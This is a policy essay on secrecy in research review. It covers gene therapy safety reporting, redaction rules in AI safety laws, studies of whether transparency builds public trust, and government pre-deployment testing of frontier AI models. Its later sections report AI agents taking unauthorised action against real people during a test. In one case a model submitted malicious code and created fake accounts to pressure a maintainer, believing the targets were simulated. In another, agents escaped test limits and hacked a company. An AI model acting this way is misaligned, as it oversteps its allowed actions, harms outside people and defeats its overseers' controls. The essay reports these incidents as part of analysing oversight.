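The sharpest dispute over commercial secrecy concerned patients' side effects. Jesse Gelsinger died in September 1999 after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus, called an adenovirus, carrying a gene for a liver enzyme. NIH then asked everyone running trials with similar viruses for their records of serious adverse events, such as deaths and unexpected hospital stays, and received reports of 691. Its guidelines required researchers to report these events immediately, but they had done so for only 39, less than 6 per cent.

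Many of the patients had advanced cancer or other grave illnesses, so the total does not show how often the treatment was to blame. Some sponsors had reported events to the FDA and thought that was enough. The FDA kept reports confidential, while NIH's process was public. Some sponsors had marked the reports they sent to NIH as confidential or resisted their release.

This kind of secrecy can lead to deaths. The Institute of Medicine later pointed out that the harmful effects of a virus or delivery method may become apparent only when someone compares several trials, and that an individual researcher may not know of them. A company that hides side effects seen in its trials therefore keeps a warning from other companies' patients.

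In 2001 NIH brought its reporting deadlines into line with the FDA's. Researchers had to report serious events that were unexpected and associated with the treatment within 15 days, or within 7 days if the event was fatal or life-threatening. They could still label data as a trade secret or commercially confidential, but NIH would now ask them to justify the label and decide for itself whether to accept it. If it accepted the label but thought that publishing the data would help people understand an important safety issue, it would ask the owner to agree to their release, and could not publish them without that agreement.

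In January 2001, the FDA proposed publishing information about trials of gene therapy and of transplants of animal tissue into people while the trials were under way. It would have released protocols, consent forms, safety data and reports of side effects, but not trade secrets or patients' identities. The proposal never took effect, but it shows that the FDA, which was best placed to know what companies' files contained, thought it could separate the safety information from the manufacturing secrets.

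The companies' fears had some basis, since news of a death can frighten off investors and volunteers, and a rival may learn which dose to avoid without paying for the trial. But there seems to be no well-documented case in which publishing side effects let a competitor copy a gene therapy. Researchers continued to add trials to NIH's public register, but this is only indirect evidence that disclosure was tolerable, because those at institutions with NIH money had to register even if disclosure hurt them. Fear that investors will leave once they learn of a real danger is also a poor reason for secrecy.

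### Sorting an AI developer's secrets

AI developers usually withhold a model's design (its architecture), its training data and methods, the computing power they used, what their unreleased models can do, and how their safeguards work. The table sorts this information by who needs it and who could exploit it.

| Secret | What a reviewer must know | What the public needs | Who could exploit the details |
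|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Usually little beyond access to the model, unless the design makes its reasoning harder to monitor | Whether the design weakens monitoring | Rivals, a great deal |
| Training data and methods | Whether the developer removed hazardous data, trained on the test questions, or rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning | The answers to those questions | Rivals, a great deal |
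| Computing power | The total, if legal duties depend on it | Whether the model is above the legal threshold | Rivals, who could estimate costs and efficiency |
| Unreleased capabilities | Full test results and how the company uses the model | Whether a dangerous capability exists and whether safeguards are in place | Rivals, who could infer plans; attackers, who would learn what is worth stealing |
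| Safeguards | The complete design and every known failure | What kinds of safeguard exist, how often they fail and whether the company fixed the faults | Attackers, a great deal |

In most cases, the public needs a conclusion about the secret, not the secret itself. If a company says it removed the data on dangerous pathogens, its rivals learn almost nothing. Reviewers need to see much more, because they have to confirm that the company's answer is true.

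Safeguards need the most protection, but for security reasons rather than commercial ones. A precise description of a filter that blocks questions about weapons would help someone evade it much more than its failure rate would, though a high failure rate might encourage attackers. The court in the airbag case made a similar distinction between how the product performs and how the company makes it.

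Training methods are a harder case because there can be both commercial and safety reasons to keep them secret. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly has a reason to support redactions that keep rivals from speeding up, such as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment, even if they don't care about the company's profits. But the company would also gain commercially, so an outsider needs to check any claim that the redactions serve safety.

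Commercial secrets also lose their value faster in AI than in aircraft design. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, so a reviewer could set a date for reconsidering each redaction. But information about safeguards may need to stay secret for as long as the company uses them.

### What developers may black out

California and New York now require AI developers to publish safety documents, and both let them remove some of the text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

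A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act at first differed from California's SB 53, but the legislature rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has a redaction clause that matches SB 53's almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Two law firm summaries, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), confirm that developers will have to explain their redactions.

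Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets confidentiality rules for the authorities and others who apply the Act, but has no rule on what companies may delete from their own publications. The authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Act also lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, fine those that supply misleading ones, and request access to a model and its source code.

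| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, Article 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose disclosures it limits or permits | Developers' | Developers' | Authorities' |
| Grounds for secrecy | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Intellectual property and business secrets, inspections, public and national security, legal proceedings, classified information |
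| Duty to describe and justify what is missing | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | Same | None |
| Treatment of the full text | Developer keeps it for five years | Same | Authorities delete data they no longer need |

The American laws are more useful to readers because they can see that something is missing and why. But the developer decides what to redact, and neither law requires anyone to check the unredacted version. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a document breaks the rules, but would first need a reason to suspect it. A developer also does not have to disclose whether a redacted passage was important to its conclusion, whereas METR was free to disclose this at Anthropic. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk may deter the worst omissions, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made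 in good faith.

In November 2025, AI companies were still working out how to protect trade secrets under California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Martinez notes that the law mentions only the developer's own trade secrets, so a developer that wants to hide a supplier's secret has to argue that some other law requires hiding it. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law that the companies were already doing most of what SB 53 requires.

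Secrecy also makes it hard to apply a threshold based on computing power. Outsiders cannot tell which models the two state laws cover if developers don't disclose how much computing power they use. From 2027, when California's technology department recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

Some of the most important information is not published even in redacted form. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required AI developers to publish risk assessments of the models they use only internally. The Legislature removed that requirement, according to its own analysis, and the largest developers now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only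 anonymous totals once a year.

A developer reading California's totals will not be able to tell which kind of safeguard failed at a rival. Gene therapy researchers could learn much more about each other's trials from NIH's database. New York's regulator could make such details public, since S. 8828 lets it consider requiring developers to publish information after a critical safety incident.

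## Does openness make the public trust the decision?

Opening a review to the public can make participants less candid, weaken security or expose commercial secrets. Even so, supporters of openness usually argue that it is worthwhile because it increases public trust. NIH credited the RAC's openness with winning acceptance for gene technology, and the government's biosecurity advisers wanted a more transparent P3CO review for the same reason. This argument combines the claim that a decision is more legitimate if the people it affects could examine it with the claim that those people will trust it more. The first is a moral claim that surveys can't settle, but researchers have tested the second in dozens of studies.

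### Deserving trust and getting it

*Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) separates an institution's moral standing from its "perceived legitimacy", the public's belief that officials have the right to decide and that people should accept the decision. Openness can raise one and lower the other. For example, if published records reveal corruption, the public will think less of the institution, which is a good result.

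The moral case for openness is strongest where a decision puts people at risk without their agreement. People who live near a virus laboratory, unlike patients who consent to a gene therapy trial, never agree to the risk. The government accepts it on their behalf, so it owes them reasons and a real chance to dispute those reasons. This duty would hold even if publication made officials less popular. It also holds if hardly anyone reads the reasons, because anyone who doubts the decision can still look for a mistake.

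The philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed the idea that disclosure leads to trust in the 2002 Reith Lectures, a series of BBC radio talks published as *A Question of Trust*. O'Neill's aim was well-placed trust rather than more trust. To place trust well, people need some way to check what they hear and to question whoever tells them, which publishing documents does not provide by itself. Reading a virology risk assessment gives people no better reason to believe the panel if they can't interpret it or find out what its writers left out. O'Neill also thought deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and an organisation can deceive people in a document it publishes.

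Disclosure gives most people a reason for trust only if competent critics are reading, are free to object and would be heard. When Anderson misdescribed an ethics board's review at the RAC in 1990, the audience did not need to know any biochemistry, because Hershfield was in the room and corrected the statement. People who disagree with O'Neill usually reply that ordinary readers can rely on others to do this checking, but in saying so they concede O'Neill's main point.

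Who controls the disclosure also matters. De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish information that an institution releases itself from information that a reporter or whistleblower reveals, since a sceptic can dismiss the institution's own account as window dressing. After European Union ministers began meeting in front of cameras, the commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight", because the private lunches before the meetings had become much longer.

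### Reasons or the whole discussion

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, gave people short written scenarios about a decision at a school and varied how much each person learned about it. People were more willing to accept the procedure if they could see the reasoning, and a careful explanation after a closed meeting could improve acceptance considerably. Full openness did better than such an explanation only when the discussion came close to an ideal of respectful and rational argument.

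Few real committees argue like that. De Fine Licht and Naurin mention British surgeons who feared that cameras in operating theatres would reduce patients' trust, because surgeons often work to loud rock music. The music may help them concentrate for eight hours, but patients could take it for carelessness. A review panel's jokes, digressions and changes of mind could look just as bad to people who have never sat on one.

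Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, compared people who read a local council's full minutes, people who read a restricted version and people who read nothing. Those with more information thought the council less competent than those who had read nothing, perhaps because they had expected a more orderly process. Those who read the restricted version thought it less honest. A panel that must remove hazardous details from its minutes may therefore look evasive if it edits them heavily. Describing what was removed, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions, might reduce the suspicion, but the experiment did not test this.

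The experiment closest to research review concerns regulators. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about one of three agencies, which oversee financial markets, schools and health care. Everyone read a short description of the agency, and a control group read nothing more. The remaining participants read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and finally punished it. The researchers divided them into four groups:

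- one read only the decision to punish;
- one also read how the agency had reached it, including the hearings;
- one also read the main reason, which was to protect vulnerable customers, patients or pupils;
- one read both the process and the reason.

Trust was higher in these groups than in the control group for the schools and health inspectorates, but not significantly higher for the financial regulator. Across all three agencies, the differences between the five groups accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust. Giving reasons raised trust more than the other kinds of openness only for the schools inspectorate, whose decision participants found the hardest. Otherwise, people who learned only the decision trusted the agency about as much as people who learned everything.

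That result favours publishing at least the outcome of every review, but it is weaker support for openness than it looks. The control group never heard about the case and was not told that the agency was keeping anything secret, so part of the gain may have come from learning that the agency punishes offenders. The participants who read about the process also saw only a summary of it, not a record of an actual argument.

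### When openness did nothing or did harm

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 381 students, and three in South Korea, with 279. In one experiment in each country, some students read a complete account of how officials had made a decision, and others read nothing. The account made no significant difference in the Netherlands. In South Korea it lowered students' ratings of the government's competence by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, but did not change their ratings of its honesty or benevolence.

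The experiment is stronger evidence that a full account can backfire than that cultural differences explain why. The researchers suggest that Koreans are more easily disappointed because they expect more of their government. But the Dutch students read about local air pollution and the Koreans about national policy on identity theft, and the Korean comparison appears to have involved fewer than 60 students.

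The subject of the decision also seems to matter. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) argues that transparency works less well where officials trade off human life or well-being. Two Swedish experiments on less painful subjects, one on leisure and culture and the other on traffic safety, found that openness had no effect on trust. An earlier experiment about which patients the health service should treat first found that openness reduced trust. *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, also by de Fine Licht, draws on five experiments and concludes that openness can do harm in questions of life and death, and that disclosing only the justifications for a decision can work as well as fuller disclosure or better.

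Pathogen review raises one of these questions. The P3CO panel had to decide whether an experiment's benefits justified the risk of a pandemic, and an open discussion would have shown officials weighing possible deaths against scientific knowledge. Openness may therefore be least likely to increase trust in the decisions that the public has the strongest claim to examine.

People also judge a process by what others tell them about it. In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht studied 1,099 participants and found that those who believed a process was transparent thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. Their belief came mostly from cues, such as statements by outside sources, and the actual degree of openness had no direct effect on acceptance. A panel could therefore gain trust through an unearned reputation for openness, which is the kind of misplaced trust that worried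 O'Neill.

General assurances of openness may not help either. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) found that telling American adults about their rights under FOIA left their trust in government agencies unchanged or slightly lower. But secrecy does seem to count against a decision once people know about it. *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* (Juhl and Hilpert, 2019) found that an agreement negotiated in secret was almost 16 per cent less likely to win public approval than an otherwise identical one negotiated openly. In a thesis at Central European University, Mackeviciute found that people who knew information had leaked thought the procedure less fair and the council less trustworthy. HHS may have lost public trust in a similar way in 2019, when people learned from journalists that it had approved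 the bird flu projects.

### What the studies add up to

The largest recent synthesis is Wang and Guan's meta-analysis, *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022). It combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that transparency had a small positive effect on trust, averaging 0.13. The effect was weaker for transparency about decision-making, the kind that matters most here, and for information that governments publish online.

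Even that average could be too high if it includes many surveys in which the same people rate both the government's openness and its trustworthiness. A respondent's mood may affect both ratings, making the two appear linked even if neither causes the other. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, found 46 studies published up to July 2021 and set aside 19 for this reason. Nine in ten of those had reported that transparency increased trust, and none that it reduced trust. Of the remaining 27, ten found an increase, six a decrease and three no effect, while eight had mixed results. Among the nine studies of how governments make decisions, three found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect.

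Average trust can also change little while people become more divided. In an Irish experiment that Ripamonti describes, reading detailed information about how the government had handled Covid-19 increased trust among people who already trusted the government and reduced it among those who did not. Publishing more about gain-of-function research might have the same effect, because many people made up their minds about it during the pandemic.

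Small or uncertain effects on trust are no reason to keep reviews closed. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 187 studies and found that transparency has a better record of increasing public participation and reducing corruption than of increasing trust. Publishing careful reasons has usually done about as well at gaining acceptance as publishing the discussion. This supports the middle position on acceptance, but it does not show that the published reasons are true or complete.

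### Gene therapy and pathogen research

No survey seems to have asked people whether they trusted the RAC, which was open, or the P3CO panel, which was closed, so comparing the two can't show whether openness builds trust. Most people have probably never heard of either body. In the Dutch experiment on regulators, 94 per cent of participants recognised the name of the health care inspectorate, but only 54 per cent said they knew reasonably well what it did. Polls about gene therapy or gain-of-function research wouldn't measure trust in the reviewers, because someone can approve of a technology without having any opinion of the body that reviews it.

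Events offer some indirect evidence. Congress never passed the bills that would have taken control of gene splicing away from NIH, and public resistance saved the RAC in 1996. But attitudes to the RAC's field went from alarm in the 1970s to relative calm and then to a crisis after Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999. The RAC met in public throughout, so its openness cannot explain those swings, though it may have softened them.

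The evidence on the closed panel is no clearer. The scientists who protested in 2019 were angry about the secrecy, but they also opposed the research. Much of the later suspicion concerned experiments in Wuhan, including one that never went to the panel.

If a survey showed that Americans trusted gene therapy review more than pathogen review, it could not show how much of the difference was due to openness. Gene therapy offers treatment to sick people and mostly endangers patients who have agreed to take part, while an escaped virus could kill people who get no direct benefit from the research. Many people also came to blame a laboratory for the Covid-19 pandemic, and the argument about its origin became partisan. Gene therapy had no comparable disaster or political fight in those years.

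Distrust may also have led to the secrecy. HHS set up its closed panel after the H5N1 dispute and a three-year funding pause, and officials later cited threats as a reason to hide members' names. Ripamonti suggests that distrust may instead lead to openness. In a study of national budgets, more open governments were less trusted, possibly because distrusted governments publish more to win people back. The European Union opened up its lawmaking after voters turned against it in the early 1990s, but de Fine Licht and Naurin conclude that too many other things were changing for anyone to say what the openness had achieved.

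### A study that could settle it

The Dutch experiment on regulators is a good template for testing whether openness builds trust. Researchers could ask people to read about the review of a gene therapy trial or a virus experiment, and randomly assign each person to see the decision alone, the decision with reasons, or the decision with reasons and either edited minutes or a full transcript. Another group should learn that the panel met in secret and would publish nothing, a comparison the Dutch control group did not provide. Using the same formats for both technologies would separate the effect of openness from people's feelings about viruses.

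If openness changes trust by 0.13 standard deviations, a study would need about 930 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The Dutch experiment had about 100 in each group for each agency.

The experiment should also measure whether people trust the right decisions. Some of the reviews could contain a serious flaw, such as a panel overlooking a laboratory's history of accidents, and some readers could also see an independent expert's comment. Researchers could then check whether trust falls when the review is bad, which is closer to what O'Neill wanted than higher average trust.

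People who spend ten minutes on an invented case may react differently from people who live near a laboratory, so a field trial should follow. The national panel would probably review too few projects for a trial, since its predecessor only ever reviewed four. Local biosafety committees are numerous and have had to post their minutes since June 2025. Researchers could randomly assign households near the committees' institutions to receive the minutes, a one-page statement of the committee's reasons, or nothing. They could then survey all the households a few months later and again after any accident. If households that received the reasons judged the committees as accurately as those that received the minutes, little would be lost by closing the meetings and publishing an account of them. If only readers of the minutes noticed bad reviews, that would be a strong argument for open discussion,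 even if those readers trusted the committees less.

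## What government AI testers may publish under their agreements with developers

The experiments on public trust give some support to publishing at least the outcome of every review. Governments that test frontier AI models often publish less than that. They depend on developers for access to the models, and most of the terms of that access are not public.

### How a test works

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test a model before its developer releases it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its counterpart in the US Commerce Department began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

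AISI described its procedure in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AISI designs the tests, decides how to score them and drafts the report before it receives the model.
2. The developer supplies the model it plans to release. AISI also asks for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further.
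3. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
4. If the results are worrying, experts probe the model by hand for another week or two. A large jump in capability can justify several weeks of work.
5. AISI reports its findings to the developer before release.
6. The developer decides whether to release the model.

Testers want versions with weakened safeguards because safeguards can fail. A model that refuses to explain a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and someone may find a way around the refusal. Testing only the public version could miss that ability.

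The AI Safety Institute (2024) stated that it was not a regulator, did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and was not responsible for release decisions. It gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. The P3CO panel did produce a finding of acceptable or unacceptable, which HHS could have published. The institute has only its test results, and only the developer knows for certain what it changed in response.

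### The American agreements

On August 29, 2024, the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the terms in a few sentences. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, research ways to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

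On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements with developers. It had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All five major American developers were then taking part in the testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

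By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not yet released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. These changes let more officials see the results but did not increase public access. Classification is also a separate reason for secrecy, because even a developer willing to have its results published cannot release what the government has classified.

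Neither announcement reproduces the agreements, and the government does not appear to have published them elsewhere, so three important terms are unknown.

Scores that CAISI's own staff produce arguably fall outside FOIA's exemption for business information, but that argument would be weaker if an agreement made the scores the developer's property or promised to keep them confidential.

An agreement might let a developer block a report, remove trade secrets from it, or only read it in advance. METR told its readers what Anthropic could redact.

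A secret about a new model loses much of its commercial value when the developer releases the model. But if testers must keep their findings confidential until release, findings about a model that a company uses only internally might never become public.

Even if an agreement gave CAISI broad freedom to publish, some material would stay secret because the Trade Secrets Act would still apply. An agreement that didn't mention a developer's training methods would not by itself allow CAISI to publish them.

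The agreements have not prevented all disclosure. In 2025 CAISI and AISI looked for security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies gave the testers details of safeguards and tools that were not public. The companies then published blog posts about the improvements they had made, and both AISI and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) directed readers to the posts.

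This was better than usual, since companies rarely document a specific response to an outside finding. But the public learned about the weaknesses mainly from the companies responsible for them. Readers cannot tell whether the companies left out a serious problem, or whether the testers would have been free to mention it.

CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The administration can still restrict what CAISI publishes. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities.

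### The British terms

AISI has been more open about its policy, but not about its contracts. In February 2024 it committed to publishing "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests.

A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, so AISI has asked for guarantees that companies will not log its tests. This risk justifies hiding the questions, but not the scores or the name of the model. Hiding the questions also prevents readers from checking whether they were any good.

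"Select" is a weaker promise, because AISI has not published rules for choosing what to release. Suppose it tests ten models and publishes reports on the six whose developers raise no objection. Even if every report were accurate, readers would get too favourable a picture of the industry. A list of completed tests would let them see that four reports were missing, though a developer might object that listing an unannounced model would reveal its plans.

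AISI drafts its reports before testing, which could also protect against selective reporting. If it gave each plan to an independent person, that person could later check whether AISI had dropped a test with an embarrassing result. The plans are apparently for internal use, with review by research directors and outside advisers.

Within AISI, only people on a named list can see the material for a given test, and each company and exercise has a code name. In late 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might be relevant to national security, so a developer may not always learn everything AISI finds about its model.

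Some general agreements between Britain and developers are public, such as the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. The memorandum suggests expanding OpenAI's partnership with AISI to include a programme for sharing technical information. It is voluntary and not legally binding, but it is also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which leaves open whether a binding contract governs the tests.

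### Three publications, from anonymous to named

AISI's publications are better evidence of its freedom to publish than its policy is. In May 2024 it released its first results, for five models that it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, several models answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. All the models tested remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

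Policymakers could learn something about the industry from these findings, but readers could check almost nothing. Outsiders could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. The number of models is also uncertain, because AISI's later account of its early work refers to published results for four.

In November 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December another on OpenAI's o1. The reports named the models and compared their scores with those of other models. The US institute gave o1 a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45 per cent of them, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. Other researchers could run the same challenges on the released model to check the result. The biology questions were largely private,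 so readers had to take more of those results on trust. Both reports came out after the models were released, too late to inform a public debate about whether to release them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) made its 2026 disclosures after a failure in its own testing. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had been running a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* appeared a week later, along with a full technical report.

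On October 23 AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The researchers put the model into simulated versions of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

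| | May 2024 results | Late 2024 joint reports | 2026 incident publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Colour names, versions unknown | Named | Mythos 5 named in the worst case |
| Evidence published | Headline findings | Scores beside those of other models | Number of runs, technical report, research paper |
| Test material | Private questions | Some public challenges, some private questions | One challenge, then simulated versions of it |
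| What a reader can check | Almost nothing | The scores on public challenges | The researchers' reasoning, against a separate analysis by Anthropic |

The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) mentions a separate analysis by Anthropic. That analysis is especially useful because readers can compare how the tester and the developer interpreted the same event, much as METR compared two versions of Anthropic's risk report.

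The October study is also some evidence that AISI will publish unwelcome findings about a company it depends on. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic saw the study first or could have asked for changes. The incident was unusual because it took place on AISI's own systems and affected people outside, which gave AISI a strong reason to disclose it. The study is therefore weaker evidence of what AISI could publish after an ordinary test of an unreleased model.

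AISI has since given a broader warning. In a letter to the prime minister, which the government published on November 30, it wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is four pages long, too short to include much of the evidence for AISI's judgment. AISI doesn't need a company's permission to publish a general warning, because it contains no information about a particular model.

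### When the models stopped coming

Publication rules do not help if the tester never receives the model. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad. The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra.

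On September 24 *Politico* reported a wider cause, a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director that OpenAI and Anthropic not share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the affected models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had released two days before *Politico*'s report. AISI could presumably still test the public versions as any customer could, but it would need the developers' help to get versions without safeguards.

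A senior US official gave *Politico* two reasons. Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it let partners have the models, and the developers were American companies. The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security reason makes sense for a model that can find weaknesses in software, since officials would want to repair their own systems before the model spreads. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model from an allied government's laboratory than from the general public. AISI's July incident might have been a better reason, but the official did not cite it. The claim about policy is also hard to check because the US government has published no record of when it tests each model. AISI's test of Astra fits the claim only if American officials had finished with that model first.

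The request lasted a few weeks. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to models before release. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", Narayan told Bloomberg, as quoted in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Neither government appears to have published the terms of the reversal, and it is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

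A tester without legal powers can therefore lose its access even when the developer has no dispute with it. The White House only asked, and Anthropic appears to have complied. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future. That would also reduce what the public learns, because for now AISI publishes more than CAISI.

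AISI could at least disclose when it has not tested a model, without revealing trade secrets or dangerous methods. Its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. If AISI routinely disclosed such gaps, people would not have to learn about them from a newspaper.

British politicians had already begun to question the voluntary system. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She was writing about a different incident, in which OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords had asked about giving AISI binding regulatory functions. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point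 of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

A legal right of access would make it harder for a developer to refuse AISI, but it would not bind the US government, which had already banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos that summer before restoring access. A British law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there.

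## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier AI models

The US government reviews frontier AI models under a framework that it finished in August and has not published. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with Britain's testers, outsiders could not tell whether the request followed a written rule. The executive order behind the framework is public, and the review it creates is the closest AI counterpart to P3CO review. In both systems, officials privately examine a risky project before it goes ahead, and they see only the cases that someone sends them.

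### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days from June 2 to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. Together they are meant to work like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
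2. A developer with a model under development asks the government whether it is covered.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, defence officials.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
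5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to help them protect critical infrastructure.

The order disclaims any licensing power and creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge the NSA's decision, and the public could not use it to insist on a review.

Unlike the P3CO rules, the order requires no verdict on a model beyond whether it is covered. It does not specify what officials should do with their 30 days, so they might repair their own systems, warn the developer or press for a delay. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so on the order's wording a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not be covered.

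How much the public should see of the system depends partly on how voluntary it is. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies can decline to share their models but cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers refuse to take part. But developers had a strong reason to cooperate. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved partners, then lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government.

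*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, the framework's terms are much closer to law than to a private agreement, which strengthens the case for publishing them.

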